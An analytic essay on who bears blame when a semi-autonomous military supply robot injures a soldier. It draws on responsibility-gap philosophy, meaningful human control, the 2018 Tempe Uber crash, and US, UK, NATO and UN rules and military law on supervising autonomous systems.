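A good drill makes accidents rarer, but a robot can still hurt someone while its supervisor is looking elsewhere. A supervisor who could neither foresee the harm nor prevent it doesn't deserve the blame. Often someone else made a choice that contributed to it, such as giving the supervisor too many tasks or approving the robot after too few tests. It's also possible that nobody did anything wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases are ordinary accidents or a new moral problem created by robots.

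### One injury, five versions

Suppose a supply cart is driving itself along a track behind a building during an exercise. The squad leader has ordered a rifleman to supervise it while watching the road in front, and to look at the screen for five seconds in every 30. The cart travels at two metres per second, so it covers 50 metres between looks. During one gap it reaches a soldier kneeling in tall grass. The software classifies him as a bush, and the cart runs into him and breaks his leg. The supervisor was watching the road as ordered, the cart sent no alert, and nobody in the squad knew that the software was poor at recognising kneeling people.

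Four other versions change one fact each:

- The soldier who ran the cart that morning had warned the supervisor that it sometimes fails to stop for people kneeling in grass.
- Traffic on the road had doubled, and the overloaded supervisor had skipped several looks at the screen to keep up.
- The supervisor's tablet vibrated to report an obstacle, but the supervisor ignored it and went on watching the road.
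- The supervisor happened to be looking and saw the kneeling soldier in time, but the tablet had no stop button.

The injury is the same in all five, so any difference in blame has to come from what people knew and what they could do.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. Applied to the original version of the case, the argument runs like this:

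1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could foresee it and had control over it.
2. The supervisor could not foresee the injury and had no control over it.
3. The same is true of everyone else, including the squad leader and the people who built the cart.
4. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not foresee and control. Normally, he argues, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator, who learns from it what the machine will do. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. In some accidents nobody is to blame, neither operator nor maker, and society bears the loss, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive.

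He expects more such cases as machines learn while in use. A Mars rover might store pictures of the ground it has crossed, record how difficult each stretch was to cross, and use this information to choose a route that ends in a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmers couldn't know what the rover would learn there. His example closest to the cart is a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child.

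The cart fits this pattern only partly. If the army freezes the software before issuing the cart, the makers can test the same software the squad will use. Matthias would reply that a neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned, so testers can only try examples and draw conclusions. But a kneeling soldier is an obvious example to try with a machine built for infantry.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. He rules out each candidate for blame. The programmers may have disclosed that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they can't predict the choices of a machine that learns. The commander didn't control those choices. The machine can't be responsible because responsibility requires being a fit subject for punishment, and a machine can't suffer. Sparrow compares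 the machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control fully but too young to answer for what they do.

He thinks this matters because respect for the dead requires that someone can be held responsible for killing them. An army that uses such weapons therefore has to wrong either the victims, by holding nobody responsible, or the officer, by punishing the officer for something they didn't control.

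Sparrow's argument doesn't cover the cart. He grants that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He also grants that sometimes nobody is to blame for an accident, and objects only to weapons for which that would typically be the case. His fighter pilot example is closer to the supervisor's position. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on software that labels aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it's unclear how much of the decision was the pilot's.

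Some philosophers deny that machines make decisions we need to worry about. An essay on Practical Ethics concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". On that view, an investigator should treat the cart like a truck with bad brakes and look for the people who let it onto the track.

### Blame for earlier choices

A drunk driver who cannot brake in time may still be to blame for the crash, because they chose to drink when they knew they would drive. Foresight and control therefore matter at the time of the choice that led to the harm, which may be well before the harm occurs.

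The supervisor's earlier choices could include skipping training on the cart or claiming to understand a tablet they had never used. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let its operator do what they ought to do. A pilot who never checks, and then can't avoid a collision, may be responsible for it. But the pilot also depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so designers have a matching duty to make that check reasonably easy. Wright and colleagues similarly note that the interface design, settled long before the team went out, determines whether a person can question a robot or correct its goals.

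In the original version of the case, the supervisor made no such mistake. They had done the training, and no check a rifleman could reasonably carry out would have revealed the problem with kneeling people. This supervisor's earlier choices don't make them blameworthy, but looking at earlier choices gives an investigator a reason to examine those of other people.

### Who controlled the risk?

Several people may each have contributed a little to the injury. The developer trained the software mostly on people standing up, a test officer approved it without trying tall grass, and the squad leader set a schedule that left the cart unwatched for 25 seconds at a time. None of them could have predicted this injury. Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to those who deploy a weapon once its makers have disclosed its limits. That seems right if the people who deploy it hear about those limits, but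 a rifleman won't learn of them from a warning on page 90 of a manual in a headquarters office.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that a commander can lack control over a particular harm and still control the risk of it. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would occur in none of those situations without the order. The squad leader doesn't control whether this soldier breaks his leg, because in many similar situations the cart would miss him. But the leader does control the risk that the cart will hit someone, because sending it creates that risk and keeping it parked removes it.

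He illustrates the point with a killer whose machine picks one of two victims at random. The killer is plainly responsible even though the machine determines who dies.

A risk can be foreseeable even when nobody could predict the particular injury. Suppose tests show that the cart fails to stop for one kneeling soldier in 200, and that it will meet 40 of them during the exercise. If the failures are independent, the chance that it hits at least one is

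$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{200}\right)^{40} \approx 0.18$$

A leader would be reckless to accept an 18% chance that moving some water cans would injure someone. If the cart failed once in 200,000 times, the chance would be about 0.02%, and the same broken leg could be nobody's fault.

Matthias dismisses such figures in a footnote, because a statistic about how well most elevators perform doesn't rule out an error. That is true, but people are routinely responsible for risks they take without knowing the outcome. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is responsible, even though he didn't know the child would step out.

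Himmelreich's reply has limits, some of which he states himself. Control is only part of what makes someone responsible, and by "responsible" he means that a commander must answer for the decision, not necessarily that they deserve blame. In his example, a commander sends rangers to rescue an injured climber on a mountain, and the climber and a ranger die. The commander has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but is to blame only if it was reckless or negligent. Himmelreich therefore shows that someone must answer for the cart, but there may still be nobody to blame.

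His reply also applies only to people who had a choice. A rifleman whose leader fixed both the route and the times for looking at the screen had very little control over the risk. If the company ordered the squad leader to use the cart, the company commander bears more of the blame.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

Someone could still take responsibility even if nobody was at fault. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever a robot does, even if that agreement is their only link to its actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

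A battalion commander might sign a statement for the cart before the exercise. After an accident, the commander would explain what happened to the injured soldier, arrange treatment and compensation, and have the cart repaired or withdrawn. The commander can do all of this, which is most of what the soldier needs, without finding someone to blame.

A commander who signs is still not to blame for an unforeseeable accident, though, so punishing them for one would be unfair. The arrangement could become a mere formality if commanders who sign never face any consequences. It would also be wrong to ask a private for such a promise, because a private under orders isn't free to refuse.

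### Moral crumple zones

In practice, an army may find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents with automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator nearest to the accident takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. Airline pilots are in this position, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots responsible throughout.

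After the cart accident, it would be accurate to report that the "operator failed to monitor the vehicle", since the supervisor wasn't looking. That finding would also be convenient for the army, which could discipline one rifleman, keep using the cart and leave the schedule unchanged. The next supervisor would then have the same 25-second gaps.

Outsiders may blame the robot too little when its supervisor also made a mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imagined crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made an error, people blamed that one more. When both had, people blamed the machine less than the person. The cases were fictional, but an investigating officer may have the same tendency.

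### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

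The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The driver spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the crash.

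The Board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against their complacency. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings of the drivers.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no jury weighed her fault against the company's.

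Memex's *This morning’s Observer column* places the driver in a moral crumple zone, alongside the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France jet. The term fits in one respect, because prosecutors charged the person nearest to the machine and nobody who had designed the car or run the test programme. But the driver had a good deal more control than the term suggests. She had a clear view of the road and a brake pedal. She also had to monitor diagnostic messages on a dashboard screen and tag events for later review, according to the Board's preliminary report, but it was the phone that drew her eyes from the road. Both she and the company could have prevented the death.

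The Tempe safety driver most resembles the cart's supervisor in the version where the supervisor ignored an alert, though even that supervisor was watching the road on orders rather than looking at a phone. In the original version, the supervisor is like a safety driver whose employer has told them to look out of the side window for 25 seconds in every 30. The Tempe case is therefore a poor precedent for blaming that supervisor, but a better one for examining the organisation, because Uber's decision to remove the second crew member is much like a squad leader's decision to give the supervisor a second task.

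### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two necessary conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control. Having a person "in the loop" isn't enough to meet them, because that person may lack the information or the means to change what matters.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The squad wants the cart to stop because a person is in the way, so the cart should stop for people in any posture. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow. A cart that stops only for upright shapes has the same defect, and it would pass any test in which everyone was standing.

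Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The condition fails if one person has the first kind of understanding and someone else has the second. For example, the programmers may know about the kneeling problem but think that safety is the squad leader's job, while the squad leader accepts that job but has never heard of the problem. This seems the most likely way for a real responsibility gap to arise with a squad robot, and it doesn't require advanced AI.

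The table shows which of the two conditions each of the five versions meets. The cart and its supervisor count as one system, because a supervisor who steps in can make up for the cart's mistakes.

| Version | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Fails: the cart doesn't respond to a kneeling person and the supervisor isn't looking | Fails unless a developer, tester or leader understood the risk and accepted responsibility for it |
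| Warned | Possible, but only if the supervisor has time to act on the warning | To the supervisor if they kept the warning to themselves; to the leader if they passed it on and nothing changed |
| Overloaded | Fails once the supervisor can't keep up | To whoever set both tasks and could see the traffic, unless the supervisor hid the problem |
| Ignored an alert | The cart did its part but the supervisor didn't respond | Mainly to the supervisor, if most alerts are real |
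| No way to stop | Fails: nothing the supervisor knows can affect the cart | To whoever approved a cart without a stop button |

The version in which the supervisor was warned is harder to judge than it looks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. A crew who know about the error can allow for it, but a new crew unaware of it will be misled. The gauge's error is constant, whereas the cart fails only occasionally. A warned supervisor can't correct for those failures in the same way and can only look more often, which the squad leader's order may forbid. Warning supervisors without giving them time to act on the warning may do little except make them easier to blame.

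Blame for ignoring an alert also depends on how accurate earlier alerts were. If branches caused 19 of the last 20 alerts, a supervisor who had to watch a road as well had some reason to ignore the next one, and the designers share the blame.

The two conditions, tracking and tracing, are more useful for preventing accidents than for dividing blame afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to step in before harm occurs. They set no single level of reliability for tracking and let it depend on the system's purpose. If three people understood the risk, the conditions don't settle how much blame each deserves. A system can also meet both conditions while someone uses it to commit a crime, because it is responding to that person's bad reasons.

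### Do people feel less responsible beside a robot?

Tracing can fail because someone who sees the robot as a colleague may stop feeling responsible for preventing its mistakes. In the 2004 experiment mentioned earlier, *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones had people do a sorting and assembly task with a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot as their subordinate, equal or supervisor. People felt more responsible when they worked with the machine-like robot than with the human-like one, especially when the machine-like robot was their subordinate.

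That is encouraging in the cart's case, since it looks like a machine and ranks below everyone. Hinds and colleagues suggest machine-like robots for work where the robot may be unreliable and people need to feel responsible. A squad that names its robot and calls it a teammate might lose some of this benefit, but the experiment didn't test names.

Later experiments suggest that behaviour matters as well as appearance. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, found that people gave a more autonomous robot more of the credit and blame, and themselves less. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (2020), Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues had people take actions that lost them points, alone or alongside a small robot that could also act. People felt less control over the results when the robot was there, but a simple air pump in its place didn't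 have this effect.

No one could get hurt in these laboratory tasks, and a soldier might feel differently about a machine that could injure a friend. If the effect carries over, it would be strongest with the most autonomous robots, which are also the ones people are tempted to look away from for longest. A squad leader can counter it by always having one named person in charge of the robot. But supervisors may be much more or much less responsible for an accident than they feel.

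### What a commander owes the soldier who watches

A commander who wants to hold a supervisor responsible has to give the supervisor the means to foresee harm and prevent it. These include time to act, a view of the robot, the power to stop it and knowledge of how often it fails.

The time a supervisor has to react depends on the robot's speed. Suppose the cart sends an alert when an obstacle is 10 metres ahead. At two metres per second, that leaves five seconds. If the supervisor needs two seconds to turn to the screen, two to recognise a person and one to press stop, the cart reaches the person just as the supervisor presses the button. Halving the cart's speed gives the supervisor another five seconds, and the only drawback for the squad is a later delivery.

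The supervisor also needs a picture clear enough to recognise a kneeling soldier, because a label that reads "bush" would only repeat the cart's error. The stop button has to work wherever the cart goes, and the cart should stop by itself if the link drops. A private needs clear permission to press the button without asking first, even if stopping the cart delays the ammunition.

The failure rate should be given for a specific situation, as in "hits one kneeling soldier in 200", so that the supervisor knows when to look. The commander has to know the figure first. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether an enemy could take it over and how well its operators are trained. They doubt that commanders can judge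 all this in practice just because a procedure requires it, so the army has to train them too.

Finally, the order should make clear which task comes first. A leader who says "the road comes first" has accepted that the cart will sometimes go unwatched, and can't reasonably complain about that later.

In return, the supervisor has a duty to pass on warnings, respond to alerts and report when they can't do both jobs. In the overloaded version, saying "I can't watch the cart" would have given the squad leader the chance to stop it. A supervisor who could have reported the problem but stayed silent shares the blame, unless the squad punishes people for admitting they are overloaded.

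Combat may not allow all this. Sparrow points out that fighting keeps getting faster, that an enemy can jam the link between a robot and its supervisor, and that an army that requires human approval before its weapons act may lose to one that doesn't. Refusing to use a robot can also be wrong. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander who rejects artificial intelligence that could reasonably spare civilians or protect friendly forces may have "dirty hands" too. If four soldiers would otherwise have to carry a casualty across open ground under fire, sending an unwatched cart with a known fault may be the better choice.

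That reply can justify taking the risk, but it doesn't make the supervisor responsible for it. A commander who knowingly sends the cart without a working link has judged the mission worth the danger and has to answer for that decision. Filler also insists that the burden stay with the people who decide when and how to use force. The reply is weaker in training, where a commander can usually slow the cart, add a second watcher or postpone the run. Even in combat, a leader can usually spare a few seconds to tell the supervisor what the cart tends to miss.

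## What do law and military rules require of the supervisor?

Most of the written rules concern weapons, so a soldier who supervises an armed robot has specific duties of care, while one who supervises a robotic supply cart mostly follows general safety rules. The main American, British, NATO and international texts don't appear to limit how much other work either soldier may have. They call for an "appropriate" level of human judgment, care or control and leave commanders to decide what that means in each situation.

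### The American directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons with autonomous functions so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", as Arms Control Today pointed out after the Pentagon reissued it in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version a missed opportunity to clear up old ambiguities.

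American officials want the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to be flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. The Congressional Research Service explains that, in their view, people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. On that reading, a leader who sends an armed robot down a particular street for an hour may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approves each shot.

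The directive binds the whole department, from the people who design a weapon to those who use it. The armed services must certify that operators are trained, and must teach operators and commanders the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will perform, show the system's status, and provide a clear way to switch functions on and off. A tablet with no stop button, like the one in the last version of the cart accident, would break these rules if the cart carried a gun that aimed itself.

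The directive's definition of a "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between person and machine, and the services must design weapons to make failures less likely. These rules help an overloaded supervisor because they give an investigator a reason to treat a missed alert as a possible design problem.

A weapon that picks its own targets usually needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous" and doesn't need these approvals. According to Just Security, some weapons could operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For such a weapon, the supervisor's approval of each target may be all that keeps it in the less regulated category. The distinction means little if the supervisor is too busy to check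 each target properly before approving it.

### Carts and exercises

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. It therefore doesn't cover the cart that broke a soldier's leg, although a loaded cart can easily kill someone. It is less clear whether the directive covers the robots that carry breaching charges, because its list of exclusions includes mines and unguided munitions but doesn't mention demolition charges.

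The rules are also looser for exercises. The directive defines fielding as operational use, as opposed to "testing, exercises, or experiments", so soldiers could train beside a weapon that hasn't yet had its second review. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work, including field experiments.

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI apply to an unarmed cart if it uses AI. They require personnel to remain responsible for such systems and to be able to switch off one that misbehaves. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a later memo that builds on those principles.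 Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the memo, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but supervisors depend most on monitoring to learn where a robot tends to fail.

### A directive under revision

The president's deadline for updating the directive passed in early September 2026, and according to CSIS the Pentagon must review the text every year after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

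The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would put more detail into law. It would require that, "to the maximum extent practicable", people be able to supervise weapons, intervene and stop them. It would also require training for jammed and degraded conditions, certificates in both human-machine teaming and operating the system, and a central record of failures and near misses. Operators could report worries about a weapon's reliability or controls "without fear of reprisal". The bill covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so parts of it might apply to a cart.

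Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee put large parts of the Kelly proposal into its annual defense bill. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. LegiScan's *US SB4784* records that a vote to open debate on the Senate bill failed in July, with 50 in favor and 46 against. Congress still hadn't settled the final text in October, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

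### Britain, NATO and China

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to AI across the armed forces, not only to weapons. According to *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the policy covers robots and requires clear human accountability for what an AI system does. It would therefore cover a British military cart that uses AI to steer, even if the cart carried only water.

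AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* lists the five principles behind the policy: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Understanding would matter most to the rifleman in the cart case, because nobody in the squad knew that the software was poor at recognising kneeling people. A policy that requires understanding may still not give anyone time to use it.

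NATO issued its principles in 2021 and revised them in 2024. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, quotes them as calling for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Each member decides how to apply them, so they add little to what an American or British supervisor already has to do.

China, by contrast, proposed a ban only on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 paper for the UN talks. The features it lists for such weapons include the absence of human control throughout the task and being impossible to stop once started. A robot with a working stop button would not fit that description, even if its supervisor hardly ever looked at it. The American phrase is vague, but it at least concerns how much judgment the person exercised.

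### Precautions in attack

In war, an armed robot's supervisor also has to follow the law of armed conflict. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. An attack has to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but accepts much of this as binding custom.

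It isn't always clear who "decides" on an attack. Until 2005, Switzerland held that these duties applied only to commanders of battalions and larger units. A rifleman who approves a robot's shot seems to be deciding in the ordinary sense of the word. If the robot fires without approval, whoever sent it probably made the decision.

The duty to stop an attack is weak when the supervisor only glances at the robot, because it arises when the mistake "becomes apparent", which may never happen if the supervisor is watching a road. The duty to verify is more demanding because it applies before the attack. It requires everything "feasible", which Britain understands to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If a squad leader has a soldier to spare but still gives the robot's supervisor a second job, a lawyer could argue that the leader didn't do everything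 feasible. This is the closest the law of war comes to limiting a supervisor's workload, and it would apply only in war and probably only to a robot that takes part in an attack.

### Why a robot isn't a subordinate

Commanders can be held responsible for crimes their soldiers commit. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to prevent and report violations by people under their control. Under article 86, a superior isn't excused if they had information that should have led them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a violation and didn't take feasible steps to stop it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, sets a broader test. Military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should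 have known" about them and failed to act.

The difference between the two tests matters when a commander hasn't checked what the troops are doing. Suppose a rifleman plans to let an armed robot shoot prisoners. If two soldiers have told the squad leader about the plan, the leader has enough information under either test. If nobody has told the leader, but an ordinary check on the rifleman would have revealed the plan, the leader is probably not liable under article 86. In the *Čelebići* case of 2001, the judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to punish commanders merely for failing to seek information. But in 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court read "should have known" as requiring commanders to find out what their forces are doing.

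If the rifleman has no such plan and the robot shoots the prisoners because its software misidentifies them as fighters, neither article applies in the same way. Both require a violation by a human subordinate, and a robot can't intend a crime, understand an order as a legal duty or stand trial. According to a Reuters report on the UN talks, published by ThePrint, the law of war places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. Legally the robot is equipment, so the court would have to examine what the people who used it did.

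The people involved may not have committed a war crime either. Most crimes in the Rome Statute require intent and knowledge, and a supervisor who looked away had neither. A leader who sent the robot knowing that it often mistook prisoners for fighters is more likely to have committed one, but a prosecutor might be able to prove only recklessness, not intent.

As a result, harm that people cause through carelessness or by accepting too much risk goes unpunished. Victims still have some claim in law, because article 91 of the protocol makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation for violations. In *War Torts* (2016), the lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposes extending this idea so that states pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even if no individual is guilty. Jens David Ohlin focuses on the commander in *The Combatant's Stance* (2016) and argues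 that international criminal law deals poorly with recklessness.

If the original version of the cart accident had happened to a civilian in war, compensation would seem the better remedy, because it doesn't depend on finding a culprit. Punishing recklessness would suit the commander who had seen the failure rate and ignored it. Treating the robot as a legal subordinate would be worse than either, since the robot can't obey a warning about what the law requires.

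### The UN talks

Governments have been discussing new rules in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript of the final session, the group's mandate was to draw up elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose a new binding treaty.

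The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft from December, names "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as the standard for using autonomous weapons. It would ban weapons that can't comply with the law of war, but would let armies keep a few "solely for the purposes of training" and for developing countermeasures. In an exercise, a soldier might therefore encounter a weapon that nobody could lawfully use in combat.

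The wording on responsibility is firmer. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* welcomed a sentence saying that people can't transfer responsibility to machines. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says the drafters also replaced "user" with "operator" in their description of these weapons, which shifts the wording towards the person at the controls. A squad leader who sends a robot is clearly its user but less clearly its operator, so the change could matter if it spread to the parts of the text on responsibility.

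Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected in January that the drafters had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. The July 2026 draft report appears to have restored much of this. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of war, one paragraph of the draft requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Another requires human judgement and control and lists practical measures for achieving it. The expert group issued another draft on September 3, and the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists a final report.

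The treaty's review conference in November 2026 was to consider what should follow. Any new protocol it adopted would not yet bind soldiers, because under the treaty a protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it.

### When a robot hurts someone in training

Ordinary safety and military law mainly govern an accident in a peacetime exercise, because the law of war doesn't apply to it. The US Army's range-safety regulation, AR 385-63, requires a danger zone around live fire that covers everywhere a round or fragment might land. A gun on a robot complicates this because the robot can drive and turn, and range planners have to decide what happens if it does both at the wrong moment.

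In October 2007, a computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatla, South Africa, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Early reports suggested a software fault, but the defence ministry later blamed a mechanical one. The gun was much larger than any squad robot. Closer supervision might not have helped, because a burst takes less time than a person needs to react, but keeping people out of the line of fire protects them whatever the cause of the malfunction.

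In a US Navy accident off California in 2025, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. He was rescued. Reuters reported that software failures and human error contributed to this and another drone-boat accident, so supervision seems to have played a part. Accidents with squad robots are harder to find in public records, and a central record like the one in the Senate bill would help trainers learn from them.

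The American military services can investigate an accident in two ways. A safety investigation is meant to prevent similar accidents, and the services generally can't use its findings to punish anyone. They can use findings from a separate legal or administrative investigation to discipline people. Keeping the two apart encourages supervisors to admit that they weren't watching the robot.

A supervisor could face a charge of dereliction of duty under article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The prosecution must show that the supervisor had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. Neglect means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. The road is one of those circumstances, so a rifleman who kept to the squad leader's schedule has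 a good defence. Honest ineptitude isn't dereliction, so a soldier who tried but couldn't keep up is also protected.

The soldier with the broken leg has fewer options. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), American service members have generally been unable to sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. The soldier would get medical care and perhaps disability pay, but no court would examine the squad leader's schedule. British soldiers have been able to sue their defence ministry for negligence in training since 1987, so a British court might consider whether the supervisor had too much to do.

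The American soldier could still sue the cart's manufacturer. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor has a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government didn't. A manufacturer that knew about the kneeling problem and didn't disclose it would lose that defence, but one that told a procurement office might keep the defence even if the warning never reached the rifleman.

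### Does any rule limit the supervisor's other work?

The table sets out the nearest wording in each text. None of it amounts to a limit.

| Text | Covers an unarmed cart? | Nearest wording or requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | No | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | Yes, if it uses AI | Clear human accountability for outcomes |
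| NATO principles | Yes, if it uses AI | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Additional Protocol I, article 57 | Only in war | "constant care"; "everything feasible" to verify a target |
| U.S. Senate bill, not law | Possibly, through its AI provisions | Ability "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force" |
| CCW GGE on LAWS draft, not law | No | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |

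American engineering standards can require a contractor to analyse the operator's workload when designing a system. But they don't bind the squad leader, who can give the operator another task, such as watching a road, long after the analysis is finished.

There are good reasons to leave the decision to commanders, who know the robot, the job and the soldier. A rule that every robot needs a full-time supervisor could stop a squad from sending a cart for a wounded soldier if nobody was free to watch it. Robots are also improving quickly, so a limit that made sense for this year's cart might needlessly tie up a soldier watching the next one.

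The case for a fixed limit is that people judge their own overload badly. In the experiments with the robot that asked questions, people missed more on the road without feeling any busier, so supervisors can't rely on how busy they feel, and leaders can't rely on asking them. A private is also poorly placed to refuse a second task, and a fixed limit would give the private a rule to point to. It would also give an investigator something to check besides whether the private was looking.

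Since 1981, US rules have barred airline crews from duties not needed for safety during critical phases of flight, such as take-off and landing, and barred airlines from assigning them. An army could similarly bar a robot's supervisor from other tasks while the robot is moving near people or ready to fire, and let commanders decide at other times.

It could also limit how far a robot travels unwatched. If the path ahead is clear for $D$ metres and the robot moves at $v$ metres per second, the longest permissible gap between looks is

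$$g = \frac{D}{v}$$

If a machine has 20 clear metres ahead and moves at two metres per second, the supervisor must look at least every ten seconds. The 25-second gaps in the cart case would break this rule unless the cart slowed to 0.8 metres per second. The rule would need a margin because people can step into a clear path, but a squad leader could work out the interval before setting off.

Such a rule seems worth having in training. In combat, a commander should be able to set it aside and be held accountable for that decision. In both settings, supervisors need a safe way to report that they can't keep up. The reporting channel in the Senate bill covers unreliable weapons and inadequate controls, and Congress could extend it to workload by adding a few words.
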